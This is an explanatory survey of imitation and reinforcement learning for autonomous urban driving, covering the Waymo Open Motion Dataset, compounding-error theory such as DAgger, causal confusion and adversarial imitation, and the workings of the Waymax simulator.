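# Imitation and reinforcement learning for urban driving, and the simulators used to test them

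## How a learned driver is trained and tested

A learned driver is a program that controls a car with a neural network fitted to data, whereas older systems relied mostly on driving rules that engineers wrote by hand. Its central part is the policy, or planner, a function that takes in what the car observes and returns its next action or a short planned path. Developers fit policies in two main ways, and many recent systems use both. In imitation learning, the policy learns to reproduce recorded driving by experts. In reinforcement learning, it learns by trial and error, nearly always in a simulator, from rewards and penalties for what happens. Researchers do most of their training and testing in simulation because practice on public streets would be slow and would endanger people, and much of the argument in the field is about how far to trust simulated results.

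### From a recorded turn to a simulated one

In an unprotected left turn, a car turns across oncoming traffic at a junction where no green arrow holds that traffic back. The driver has to judge a gap between oncoming cars and also give way to anyone crossing the side street.

While the car drives, its cameras and its lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances, record the surroundings. Most simulators in this field work from a simplified scene instead of replaying those raw signals. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes how Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, produces such a scene. A detector proposes a box around each object in each lidar frame, a tracker links the boxes over time, and a third network corrects each object's whole track. Because the software runs after the drive, it can use large models and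 use later frames to clarify earlier ones, neither of which a car can do in traffic. The policy therefore trains on a cleaner picture of the junction than it would get on the road.

The simulator loads the boxes, the map and the traffic lights, and the policy takes over the car that made the recording, which then becomes the ego vehicle. In the simulator that Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023), in *Waymax*, describe, the policy can act by choosing an acceleration a and a steering curvature κ. A vehicle model then moves the car through one time step Δt. For speed v and heading θ the rules are:

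v′ = v + aΔt

θ′ = θ + κ(vΔt + ½aΔt²)

Suppose the ego vehicle enters the turn at 5 m/s, accelerates at 2 m/s² and steers along a circle with a radius of 10 metres, so κ is 0.1. After a tenth of a second, it has moved 0.51 metres, reached 5.2 m/s and turned by about 3 degrees. The policy then observes the new situation and chooses its next action. The formulas leave out friction, so vehicles in this simulator cannot skid on a wet road.

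### The Waymo Open Motion Dataset

Many of the public studies draw their scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. According to Waymo's page *Motion*, it holds 103,354 segments of 20 seconds each, with the position of every tracked object recorded ten times a second (10 Hz). Fu and colleagues mistakenly give the rate as 0.1 Hz; the 0.1 is the interval in seconds. Waymo cuts the segments into overlapping nine-second windows, each with 91 samples: ten of history, one for the present moment and 80 of the future. *MotionLM* (2023), which presents a model for forecasting how road users move, puts the number of windows at 1.1 million.

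Each sample gives an object's type (vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist), position, size, heading and velocity. The map includes lane centres and boundaries, road edges, crosswalks, speed bumps and stop signs, as well as the state of each traffic signal and the lanes it controls. Later releases add lidar points and encoded camera data, but only for the first second of each window.

The segments cover 574 hours of driving on 1,750 kilometres of road in six American cities. Ettinger and colleagues selected them by searching a far larger store of recordings for merges, lane changes, unprotected turns and close encounters with pedestrians or cyclists, so a failure rate on these scenes is a poor guide to failures per ordinary mile. The recordings include both manual and autonomous driving, without labels to distinguish them, so a policy that imitates the recording car may partly be imitating Waymo's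 software.

### Learning from recordings

Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning. It treats a recording as a pile of separate pairs, each a situation s and the action a that the expert took in it, and trains the policy π to give the expert's actions high probability. In Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, the quantity to maximise is the average log-likelihood over the dataset D:

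E₍s,a₎∼D [log π(a | s)]

If the recorded driver waited at one moment of the left turn, a policy that gave waiting a probability of 0.9 scores about −0.1 on that example, and one that gave it 0.1 scores about −2.3. Training adjusts the network to raise the average score over millions of such examples. The recordings contain positions but not pedal or steering-wheel movements, so Lu and colleagues first calculate the acceleration and steering that would have moved the car from each recorded position to the next.

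This objective has no term for collisions, so a cloned policy avoids oncoming cars only to the extent that the experts did, and only in situations like the ones they met.

### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning puts the wish to avoid a crash into the training signal. At each step the policy observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a number, the reward R(s, a). The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of all rewards to come with later ones counting for less:

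R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Fu and colleagues use 0.99, so a collision eight seconds (80 steps) ahead still counts for about 45% of its full weight.

Researchers have to choose the reward, and their choices differ a good deal. Fu and colleagues subtract one point for every step the car is in collision and one for every step it is off the road. Lu and colleagues start the penalty earlier, when another vehicle is less than a metre away, and it reaches 0.6 points at 0.4 metres. Neither scheme rewards progress, so a car that waited at a junction forever would lose nothing unless something hit it. *Scaling Is All You Need* (Harmel, Paras and colleagues, 2023), from Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox, adds a positive reward for progress along the route and penalties for speeding, harsh acceleration and running red lights or stop lines.

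Algorithms differ in how they turn rewards into a better policy. Value-based methods learn a function Q(s, a), the expected return after taking action a in state s, and the policy takes the action with the highest value. Fu and colleagues train a deep Q-network, which has to compare all the available actions, so they restrict the car's controls to a finite set of accelerations and curvatures.

Actor-critic methods can work without a fixed set of actions to choose from. They train two networks together. The critic estimates the return, and the actor, which is the policy, shifts towards actions for which the critic estimates a higher return. Lu and colleagues use a version called soft actor-critic, which adds a bonus for varied actions so that the policy keeps exploring.

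Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is the actor-critic method that Harmel and colleagues chose. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed it to prevent destructively large updates. The algorithm runs the current policy for a while and computes each action's advantage A, meaning how much better things turned out than the critic had estimated. It then makes actions with a positive advantage more probable and the others less. Let r be the new probability of an action divided by the old one. PPO maximises the average of

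min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

where clip holds r within the stated limits and ε is typically 0.2. If edging forward had a probability of 0.10 and worked out well, the objective offers no further gain once that probability reaches 0.12. On seven simulated robot tasks, with the starting random policy at 0 and the best result at 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average score of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no limit at all.

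A KL penalty is another way to constrain the policy. It subtracts from the objective a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the policy's action probabilities differ from those of a reference policy. In PPO the reference is the policy before the update, but it can also be a policy trained to imitate human drivers, in which case the penalty keeps the learned driving close to human driving during reinforcement learning.

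### Open loop and closed loop

The policy driving the car waiting to turn might creep forward five centimetres every tenth of a second where the recorded driver stood still. In an open-loop test, the evaluator shows the policy one recorded moment after another and compares its actions with the driver's. Each action is off by five centimetres, but the errors don't add up because the next recorded moment puts the car back where the human had it. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions move the car, so the errors do add up. After four seconds the car is two metres into the junction with traffic coming at it, a situation that isn't in the recording. Researchers use the term covariate shift for this difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those its own actions lead it into.

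A policy can plan well from recorded moments and still do much worse when it drives by itself. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested leading policies that drive from camera images. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second plans made from recorded moments, four of these policies planned 86 to 95% of turns successfully. When the same four drove through turns by themselves (closed-loop) in three photorealistic simulators, they completed between 9 and 68%, depending on the policy and the simulator, even though the pass rule was more lenient. The two tests use different turns, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of closed-loop driving. Still, the recorded human drives passed 88 to 100% of the closed-loop turns, and other traffic was seldom the problem, since the car hit no other vehicle in nine of ten failures. Gao and colleagues also rotated the car by 4 degrees at the entry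 to the junction. This made three policies, on the side where each was vulnerable, fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise completed.

Training, like testing, can be open or closed loop. Behaviour cloning is open-loop training. Reinforcement learning in a simulator is closed-loop, because the policy's actions affect the situations it faces next. Imitation can also run in closed loop, for instance when the policy drives and a teacher supplies the right action for each situation it reaches. Researchers can test any policy either way, however it was trained.

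### Who moves the other cars?

A closed-loop test needs a way to move the simulated agents, meaning all road users other than the ego vehicle. The simplest method is log replay, which moves each agent exactly as it moved in the recording. The motion is realistic, but the agents do not react to the ego vehicle. If the recorded driver turned after four seconds and the policy waits for six, the car behind follows its recorded motion and drives into the ego vehicle. *Imitation Is Not Enough* sorts 40 failures of the combined imitation and reinforcement policy by cause, and in 15 of them a replayed road user ran into an ego vehicle that had departed from the recording.

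Simulated traffic can react to other vehicles to some extent by following rules. The project page for Waymo's *Waymax* describes simulated cars that keep to their recorded paths but set their speed by the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula based on the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead. These cars stop behind a stationary car, while cars that only replay recorded driving pass through it. They also brake more dependably than people do, and a policy can come to rely on that braking.

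The third option is a behaviour model, a network trained on recorded traffic to predict or generate how road users move. *MotionLM*, for example, predicts their movements. Such a model can in principle yield, hesitate or push in as human drivers do, but its errors also affect the test results.

### Two numbers for a drive

Lu and colleagues introduced two measures that much of the later work reports. One is the failure rate, the share of simulated scenes with at least one collision or departure from the road. Harmel and colleagues count departures from the route rather than from the road. In their best result, on 10,000 ten-second scenes, 0.46% of scenes had a collision and 0.49% had an off-route event. The failure rate was 0.88% rather than the sum, 0.95%, because about seven scenes had both and each scene counts only once.

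The progress ratio is the distance the policy travels along the route divided by the distance in the recording. If the human covered 40 metres through the left turn and the policy covers 30 in the same time, the ratio is 75%. It exceeds 100% when the policy gets further than the human did. Readers need both this ratio and the failure rate, since a car that never leaves the stop line may have a failure rate near zero. Even together, they give an incomplete measure of driving quality. Running a red light without hitting anything does not count as a failure, but being struck from behind by a replayed car does, and a scraped mirror counts as much as a head-on crash.

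### A short history

In *ALVINN* (1988), Pomerleau reported a small neural network that learned from 1,200 computer-drawn road images and drove a van along a 400-metre path at half a metre per second. He warned that a network learning from a human driver must also be shown how to recover from mistakes. *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (Pomerleau, 1990) trained the network from a human driver in under five minutes. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) found that 30 million examples, about 60 days of continuous driving, were not enough for pure imitation, and added artificial mistakes to them. In 2022, Waymo combined imitation and reinforcement learning, using over 100,000 miles of San Francisco driving. The Waymax simulator and Zoox's experiments, which ran to 2.5 billion steps of practice, followed in 2023. Later work has trained at larger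 scale and relied less on human recordings. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) studied reinforcement learning with deliberately simple rewards. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) used self-play, in which copies of one policy control all or most of the vehicles in a scene. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) extended self-play to policies that drive from images.

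### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of study settles how well learned driving policies drive. Theory can show whether small copying errors must grow over the length of a drive, and under which assumptions. Controlled simulation experiments, in which researchers change the training method and keep the scenes fixed, help show whether the change reduces failures in those scenes. Benchmarks rank policies from different laboratories on a common test, within the limits of the simulated traffic. Scaling studies measure how performance changes with more data, larger networks or longer practice, over the range tested. Validation studies compare simulation scores with driving on real streets to check whether a better score means better driving. Only records from public roads count real crashes over real miles, but they describe whole vehicles, including their sensors, safety rules and backup systems,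 so the crash count alone cannot show how much the training method contributed.

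## Why copying human drivers can fail: the theory

Suppose a policy trained to copy a human driver chooses a different action from the human at one step in 10,000 in the situations the human meets. It then drives a ten-second scene by itself, choosing an action ten times a second. The number of steps T is 100 and the error rate e is 0.0001, so the policy would average Te = 0.01 mistakes per scene if its error rate stayed the same. The average can be up to a hundred times higher, because a mistake can take the car into situations the human didn't meet, where the error rate may be higher than e.

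### How small errors compound

To see why, follow the policy to its first mistake. Up to that point it has done exactly what the human would have done, so it is still in a situation the human could have reached. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most eₜ, the policy's error rate at that step of the human's drives. After the mistake the recordings give no guarantee, and in the worst case every remaining step goes wrong too. If each bad step costs at most 1, the extra cost compared with the human is at most

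Σₜ eₜ(T − t + 1) ≤ T Σₜ eₜ = T²e

where e is the average of the eₜ. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state this bound, which two of them had proved earlier. For the policy above it comes to 100² × 0.0001 = 1 mistake per scene. A policy gets that high only if all its errors fall on the first step. With errors spread evenly, the sum on the left is 0.505.

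Some tasks come close to this. Ross and colleagues cite one in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the item before, so after one error its outputs stay wrong until a second error flips them back. Their formula gives 0.50 mistakes at these values of T and e.

### DAgger: the policy drives and the expert corrects

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), an algorithm that trains the policy on the situations its own driving leads to. The policy first learns to copy recordings of an expert driving. Then the policy drives, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action he or she would have taken. The algorithm adds these labeled situations to the dataset, trains a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeats.

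To derive the bound for a policy with error rate e in the situations it encounters itself, suppose the policy drives the first t steps and the expert drives the rest. Moving the handover one step later changes the cost only if the two disagree at that step. The change then adds at most u, the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost when the expert drives from there on. Going from all expert to all policy takes T such moves, so the extra cost is at most uTe. If the cost is the number of disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1 and the example gives 0.01 mistakes per scene. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the drive, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again T²e.

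The figures of 1 and 0.01 describe different policies, because e measures error in the human's situations for the first figure and in the policy's own situations for the second. Error in the policy's own situations may be harder to keep low because the policy has more situations to master. DAgger's guarantee also requires a number of training rounds roughly proportional to uT, and a strongly convex training loss, which deep networks generally lack.

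DAgger still worked well in a small driving test. Ross and colleagues trained a linear controller to steer a kart in a video game, on a track floating in space. With ordinary cloning, more laps from the human did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. The drawback is that the expert has to judge the right steering and braking in situations created by the controller's driving. With real cars, some of those situations would be dangerous.

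### When the penalty disappears

The T² bound covers every possible task, including those where nothing the policy has learned helps after its first mistake. When a car is five centimetres off the human's line, what the policy has learned is usually still of some use. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) quantifies this with C, the largest ratio between how often the policy visits a situation and how often the expert does. The bound for cloning is then TCue. With u = 1 and C = 10, the example gives at most 0.1 mistakes per scene. C is infinite only if the policy reaches situations that the expert never visits, and the bound is then T²e. Spencer and colleagues guess that a finite C is fairly common in practice.

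Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, went further. The older analysis takes e as given, while they asked how many recorded drives a policy needs before it drives well. Let q be the chance that policy and expert disagree at least once in a whole drive. It makes no difference to q which of them is driving, since the two drives are identical up to the first disagreement. An error rate measured over whole recorded drives therefore carries over to closed-loop driving without any compounding, and the extra cost is at most qR, where R is the most that a drive can cost. (Someone who knows only e has to allow for q = Te and R = T, which gives T²e again.) Foster and colleagues then proved that cloning with the usual log-likelihood objective brings q down at a rate that does not depend on the length of the drive. After n recorded drives, with probability 1 − δ,

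extra cost ≤ 8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. If the only cost is a single crash, R is 1 and the length drops out entirely. If every step can cost 1, then R = T, and drives ten times as long need ten times as many recordings, where the older analysis asked for a hundred times as many.

The result requires that one of the candidate policies be the expert's own, that the same network act at every step, and that the expert always do the same thing in the same situation. If the expert's choices vary, the error falls only as 1/√n, and when every step can incur a penalty of 1, the number of recordings needed can again grow with T². If no candidate matches the expert, a factor of T can return to the error. Traffic recordings fit these conditions poorly, because the human driver saw faces and gestures where the policy gets boxes on a map, and two good drivers may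 respond differently to the same gap in traffic.

In their experiments, Foster and colleagues gave the imitator the same network design as the expert, so that a perfect copy was possible. The imitator's shortfall did not grow with the length of the task for a simulated walking robot or an Atari game. It grew mildly in a simple top-down driving game and clearly in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences also require a more complex expert.

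### Later results

Foster and colleagues also proved that, under these conditions, querying the expert cannot improve on cloning in general. But *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) measures the expert's effort in situations labelled rather than whole drives, and proves that a variant of DAgger then beats cloning when mistakes are easy to recover from. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that when no candidate matches the expert, no efficient algorithm is likely to do much better than a penalty proportional to T in the worst case.

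Steering and acceleration pose a different problem because they are continuous. A clone never reproduces a human's steering angle exactly, so it disagrees with the human at every step, and its success depends on whether these small errors die out. Suppose a car is x metres from the lane centre and a policy changes that offset by kx at each step, multiplying it by 1 + k. A human with k = −0.1 brings the car back to the centre. But the recordings stay so close to the centre that a clone with k = +0.05 might fit them nearly as well, and that clone would turn an offset of one centimetre into 1.3 metres in 100 steps.

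Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that such exponential growth can be unavoidable, even in systems where disturbances die out by themselves. Their proof uses pairs of systems that look identical in the expert's data, but where the right correction for one destabilises the other. It covers every method that learns from recordings alone and produces a smooth policy whose randomness, if any, is the same in every situation. On their hardest example, applying no control ended up better than any learned policy. Policies that commit to several actions at a time did better in simulation, as did diffusion policies, which can represent several distinct options at once. Cloning is also safe if the expert keeps the system stable and the expert's driving is sufficiently spread out. The systems in the paper are artificial,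 and nobody has shown that city driving behaves like them.

Lapses by human drivers can also make cloning harder. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an expert who acts properly with probability 1 − η at each step and otherwise at random. If a learner has only recordings, the number it needs to match the expert without the lapses grows as (1 − η)^−(T+2), where T is the number of steps. Over 100 steps, this multiplies the number of recordings by about 2.8 if 1% of actions are lapses, and by about 190 if 5% are. A learner that can query the same unreliable expert about situations it encounters itself avoids this exponential growth. The paper tested this on arithmetic and language models, so it is unclear how much the result applies to driving, but it gives a reason why DAgger often beats cloning in practice.

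### Braking because the brake light is on

A policy can also learn to copy a driver's actions from the wrong cues. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a hypothetical network trained to drive from images of the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. When the network drives by itself, the light stays off until the network brakes, so nothing prompts it to start braking for a pedestrian. If the dashboard were covered during training and driving, the network would have to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian, and would drive better despite having less information.

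The car's own recent motion can mislead a policy in the same way. If a driver switches between braking and accelerating once every five seconds, a policy that repeats its last action is right at 98% of steps. De Haan and colleagues cite another group's experiment in the video game GTA V, where a policy that saw the car's past path predicted held-out driving better than one that did not. Yet it drove about half as far and needed 2.9 interventions, compared with 1.3 for the other policy.

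Spencer and colleagues blame the failure on covariate shift made worse by feedback from the policy's own actions, not on causality. They argue that the policy can see all the relevant variables, so cloning would find the right rule if it had unlimited data covering every situation. They would use a simulator to find out where the policy goes and reweight the recordings to match. de Haan and colleagues instead train one network to work with any subset of its inputs hidden, then pick the best subset by querying the expert or by letting the policies drive and comparing their rewards. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) needs no simulator, expert queries or trial driving, but deals only with policies that repeat the previous action. According to *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), each such problem has so far needed its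 own fix or burdensome queries to the expert, and no fix has been shown to work on another problem.

### Good drivers hardly ever crash

Even a policy that attends to the right things has few examples of crashes to learn from. ChauffeurNet's training data contained no real collisions, and Bansal and colleagues expected that a policy which learned to avoid them only by implication would generalise badly. Because the imitation objective has no term for collisions, drifting 30 centimetres towards a parked truck can count as the same size of error as drifting 30 centimetres away from it. More recordings of careful driving would do little to fix this, whereas covariate shift and causal confusion can shrink as the data cover more situations.

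### What the remedies need

Besides DAgger, researchers have three main ways to deal with these problems.

| Method | Expert to query | Simulator | Hand-written penalties or reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | Yes | Yes, or a real system to drive | No |
| Perturbed demonstrations with added losses | No | No | Yes |
| GAIL and MGAIL | No | Yes; for MGAIL, with a differentiable vehicle model | No |
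| Reinforcement learning | No | Yes | Yes |

**Perturbed demonstrations.** Bansal and colleagues took recorded paths and shifted the midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction and the heading by up to 60 degrees. They fitted a smooth path from the original start through the shifted point to the original end, which gave the network examples of recovery that no human had driven. They deliberately kept the new paths that ran into other cars or off the road. Added losses penalised any overlap between the car's predicted box and other road users or the area off the road. The final version switched off the imitation loss for a random half of the examples.

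All versions of the network, including the one trained by imitation alone, coped with stop signs, red lights and lane following. This is some evidence that the worst case poorly predicts performance in easy driving. The versions differed on harder tests, each run in 20 variations. When the car started off-centre and at an angle on the way into a bend, the imitation-only version never recovered, the version with added perturbations recovered in half the cases, and the two versions that put less weight on imitation always recovered. Passing a parked car was harder. The final version hit it in 10% of cases, and every other version hit it about half the time. But the final version did worse than the next-best version behind a slow car, where it tried to squeeze past and grazed the edge of the road. With 20 cases per test, 10% is only two collisions, so the ranking of the versions is more reliable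 than the exact rates.

Bansal and colleagues also hid the car's past motion from the network in half of the examples, so that it would not learn just to continue that motion. They warned that it might otherwise stop at a stop sign only if it was already slowing down. But every version they compared had this feature, so the tests do not show how much it helped.

**Matching the situations that experts visit.** *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced GAIL, which trains two networks against each other. The policy drives in a simulator, while the discriminator learns to tell the policy's states and actions from the expert's. The policy learns to drive so that the discriminator can no longer tell them apart. Behaviour cloning matches only the expert's actions in situations the expert visited, whereas GAIL also matches how often each situation occurs. A car that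 drifts towards the kerb therefore gets a signal to come back, even though no expert labelled that moment.

The difficulty is working out which earlier action caused the drift. GAIL estimates this from many simulated drives, and the estimates are noisy. Baram, Anschel and Mannor (2016), in *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, calculated it directly with a model of how actions change the state, an approach now known as MGAIL. Bronstein, Palatucci and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Model-Based Imitation Learning for Planning in Autonomous Driving*, applied it at Waymo with a very simple vehicle model, s′ = s + a, in which the action is just the change in the car's state. If the policy chooses a = π(s), then in one dimension, leaving out randomness, the effect of the first action on the state three steps later is

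∂s₃/∂a₀ = (1 + π′(s₁))(1 + π′(s₂))

where π′ is how strongly the policy's action responds to a change in position. These are the same factors 1 + k that made the one-centimetre offset grow. MGAIL multiplies them by the discriminator's gradient at the later state, so training can correct a response that would let drift build up. Cloning scores each step separately and never calculates this product.

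In early tests, adversarial imitation scored far higher than cloning. With four demonstrations of a simulated hopping robot, Baram and colleagues report scores of 51 for cloning, 3,614 for GAIL and 3,670 for their own method. However, Spencer and colleagues found that plain cloning does well on the benchmarks used in this literature when the network's size is not restricted, so the gap may be due more to how the cloned policies were built than to compounding errors. In the Waymo study, which is closer to urban driving, Bronstein and colleagues trained on recordings from San Francisco and found that a mixture of MGAIL and cloning beat cloning alone and came close to the expert's overall performance. Their vehicle model has no physical limits, though, and a real car would need a separate controller to follow the path.

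With reinforcement learning, a policy can learn from crashes in the simulator, which are missing from the recordings of human drivers. But someone has to define good driving in a reward, and the policy will exploit whatever the reward leaves out. Keeping an imitation term in the objective, as Waymo did in 2022, lets the policy learn from human recordings the parts of good driving that are hard to specify.

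The theory doesn't establish how much these problems matter in real traffic. The length of the scene determines T, but the theory gives no values for u or C on a city street, or for how well any network can match a human driver. Prediction errors on recordings can't substitute for these values. On 10,000 held-out examples, Bansal and colleagues' imitation-only network predicted the human's path more accurately than their final version, which drove far better. Measuring the effects requires controlled closed-loop experiments.

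## How Waymax and similar simulators work

To test a driving policy in closed loop, researchers need software that can put it into thousands of recorded scenes, let it drive and score the result. Waymo released Waymax, its simulator for this purpose, in October 2023. In each run, the simulator loads a scene and replays the first second as recorded. For the remaining eight seconds, the policy observes the scene and chooses an action ten times a second. After each action, the simulator moves every road user and updates the scores.

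### Loading the scene

Fu and colleagues divide the state, meaning everything the simulator stores about a scene, into two parts. The dynamic state holds the position, heading, velocity and box size of every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian, and the colour of each traffic light. The static state holds the road edges and lane boundaries, as a cloud of points called the "roadgraph", and the routes the car could take.

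The scenes come from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset unless the user supplies others. Fu and colleagues give the dataset's length as over 250 hours instead of 574, which fits if they counted only nine seconds of each 20-second segment.

The replayed first second gives the policy a short history from which it can infer, for example, that an oncoming car is slowing down. After that second, the user chooses what controls each object.

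### Finding the routes

The policy also needs a route to follow. Waymax finds the possible routes by a depth-first search of the roadgraph from the car's initial position. The search follows one lane as far as it goes, then returns to the last fork and takes the next branch, until no branches remain. Paths along the same road as the recorded drive count as on-route, and the others count as off-route. On-route paths continue past the end of the recording, and they fork there if the road does.

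This continuation matters because a recorded drive makes a poor route by itself. Charraut, Tournaire and colleagues (2025), who built the training framework *V-Max* on Waymax, give the example of a recording that ends just short of a traffic light. A policy given that end point as its destination can tell that it should stop without looking at the light. The public dataset did not include Waymo's route paths when they wrote, so they rebuilt ten paths per scene by starting at the lane nearest the car and following the lane exits. Their paths leave out adjacent lanes, so no path includes a lane change. Progress and off-route figures from outside Waymo may therefore be based on different routes from Waymo's own.

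### Observing and acting

An observation function selects the information the policy receives. Waymax's default version converts the positions of other road users to the car's point of view and keeps only part of the roadgraph, chosen by distance. Charraut and colleagues give the policy less: the eight nearest objects, the five nearest traffic lights, ten route points spaced five metres apart, and the road within a rectangle from five metres behind the car to 70 metres ahead.

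The policy can then act in one of two ways. In the delta action space, it directly chooses the change in position and heading:

x′ = x + Δx, y′ = y + Δy, θ′ = θ + Δθ

The new velocity is the change in position divided by the time step Δt. This works for pedestrians as well as cars, but it lets a policy slide a car sideways.

The bicycle action space is for vehicles only, and the policy chooses an acceleration a and a steering curvature κ. The speed v and heading θ follow the two rules from the earlier left-turn example, and the position changes as follows:

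x′ = x + vₓΔt + ½a cos(θ)Δt²

y′ = y + vᵧΔt + ½a sin(θ)Δt²

The simulator then computes the new velocity from the new speed and heading: vₓ′ = v′ cos θ′ and vᵧ′ = v′ sin θ′. Steering therefore affects the position only one step later. The car in that example moves straight ahead for the first tenth of a second, then also moves about 2.7 centimetres to the side during the next.

Behaviour cloning needs the reverse calculation, to recover the controls from the recorded positions. The acceleration is (v′ − v)/Δt, and the curvature is the change in heading divided by the distance travelled, vΔt + ½aΔt². Fu and colleagues take the new heading from the direction of the velocity instead of the recorded box, which gave smaller errors. (They print that direction as arctan(vₓ′/vᵧ′), but their velocity formulas require arctan(vᵧ′/vₓ′).) When they ran the recorded drives through the bicycle model, the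 car stayed on average within four centimetres of its recorded position, or within nine when the controls were limited to a finite set of actions.

The model does not include a vehicle's length, so a lorry turns as tightly as a small car. *GPUDrive* (Kazemkhani, Pandya and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless reports that the model reproduces recorded paths more accurately than a standard bicycle model that includes length.

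### Scoring the drive

Waymax computes its metrics at every time step. The main ones are:

- Collision: seen from above, the vehicle's box overlaps the box of another object at the same time step.
- Off-road: every road edge has a direction, with the road on its left. A vehicle on the right of the edge is off the road.
- Off-route: the vehicle is closer to an off-route path than to an on-route path by more than a set margin, or too far from any on-route path.
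- Route progress ratio: (d − d₀)/(d₁ − d₀), where d is the distance along an on-route path to the point nearest the vehicle, and d₀ and d₁ are the distances at which the recorded drive started and ended.
- Kinematic infeasibility: getting from one state to the next would take an acceleration of more than 6 m/s² in magnitude or a curvature of more than 0.3 per metre, which is a circle with a radius of 3.3 metres.
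- Average displacement error: the straight-line distance between an object's simulated and recorded positions, averaged over all time steps.

For the yes-or-no metrics, Fu and colleagues report the share of scenes in which the event happens at least once.

The collision test ignores height, so a car passing under a bridge would count as colliding with one driving over it. Displacement error penalises a policy that sensibly waits for a larger gap than the human did. The kinematic limits are roughly the largest values in the recording cars' own logs, rounded up, so an emergency stop much harder than any in the logs would count as impossible.

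Scenes in which the human driver barely moved can inflate the average progress ratio. If the human crept forward two metres in a queue and the policy drove 20, that scene contributes 1,000%. The best policy of Charraut and colleagues averaged 169% even though it almost always kept to their estimate of the speed limit, and scenes with very short recorded drives may account for much of the excess over 100%. They also had to add a test for running red lights because Waymax lacks one.

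### The Intelligent Driver Model

Waymax can replay the other road users or let vehicles adjust their speed by the Intelligent Driver Model, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing published in 2000. Muse Technical's *Intelligent Driver Model (IDM)* gives the acceleration as

a = a_max[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]

s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(a_max·b))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed its driver would choose on an empty road, s the gap to the car ahead and Δv the speed at which that gap is closing. The driver's desired gap, s\*, depends on the minimum gap at a standstill s₀, the preferred time gap T, the maximum acceleration a_max and the comfortable braking rate b. On an empty road the last term vanishes, and the car accelerates more and more gently until it reaches v₀.

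Suppose the ego vehicle has stopped to wait for its left turn, and a simulated car approaches from 30 metres behind at 10 m/s. The encyclopaedia article *Intelligent driver model* lists the values of the original calibration: v₀ = 30 m/s, T = 1.5 s, a_max = 0.73 m/s², b = 1.67 m/s² and s₀ = 2 m. The desired gap is then

s\* = 2 + 15 + 45.3 = 62.3 m

and the acceleration is

a = 0.73 × (1 − 0.01 − 4.31) = −2.4 m/s²

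The car brakes somewhat harder than the steady 1.7 m/s² that would stop it at the ego vehicle's bumper. With a gap of 15 metres, the formula gives −11.9 m/s², which is harder braking than ordinary tyres can deliver. Unless a simulator caps the braking, such a car can avoid collisions that no human driver could.

Charraut and colleagues found other faults in the Waymax version. A car that reaches the end of its recorded path continues in a straight line, even if the road curves. Cars that never moved in the recording start at the end of their path, so parked cars and cars waiting at red lights also drive off in a straight line. The team judged this traffic too unrealistic to use and tested only against replayed traffic.

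### Putting the simulation on one chip

A graphics processor (GPU) is fast when it applies the same operation to many numbers at once. Recorded scenes don't suit it well, because one junction may have 12 road users and the next 90. Harmel and colleagues, who built a similar simulator at Zoox, solve this by setting a maximum size for each type of data and padding the unused places with dummy entries. Waymax allows for 128 objects, so a scene with 12 road users has 116 empty rows, and a marker on each row shows whether it holds a real object.

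The program must also follow the same steps whatever the data contain, so it checks for collisions by calculating the overlap for every pair of boxes, including dummies, not just for cars that are close together. It then uses the markers to discard the results that don't count.

Waymax runs simulations with two pure functions, whose output depends only on their inputs and which change nothing else. The `reset` function turns a recorded scene into a starting state, and `step` takes a state and a set of actions and returns the next state. Because neither function stores anything between calls, a program can safely apply them to many scenes at once, or return to an earlier state and try a different action.

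The simulator's functions use JAX, a Python library for numerical computing. JAX converts them into basic array operations, and a compiler turns these into a single program for the GPU. If the policy and the training algorithm also use JAX, they can become part of the same program. The policy's action then reaches the simulator, and the reward reaches the training algorithm, without passing through the CPU. The program can also calculate gradients through the simulation, which show how a change in an early action would alter the car's later positions. Methods such as MGAIL need these gradients.

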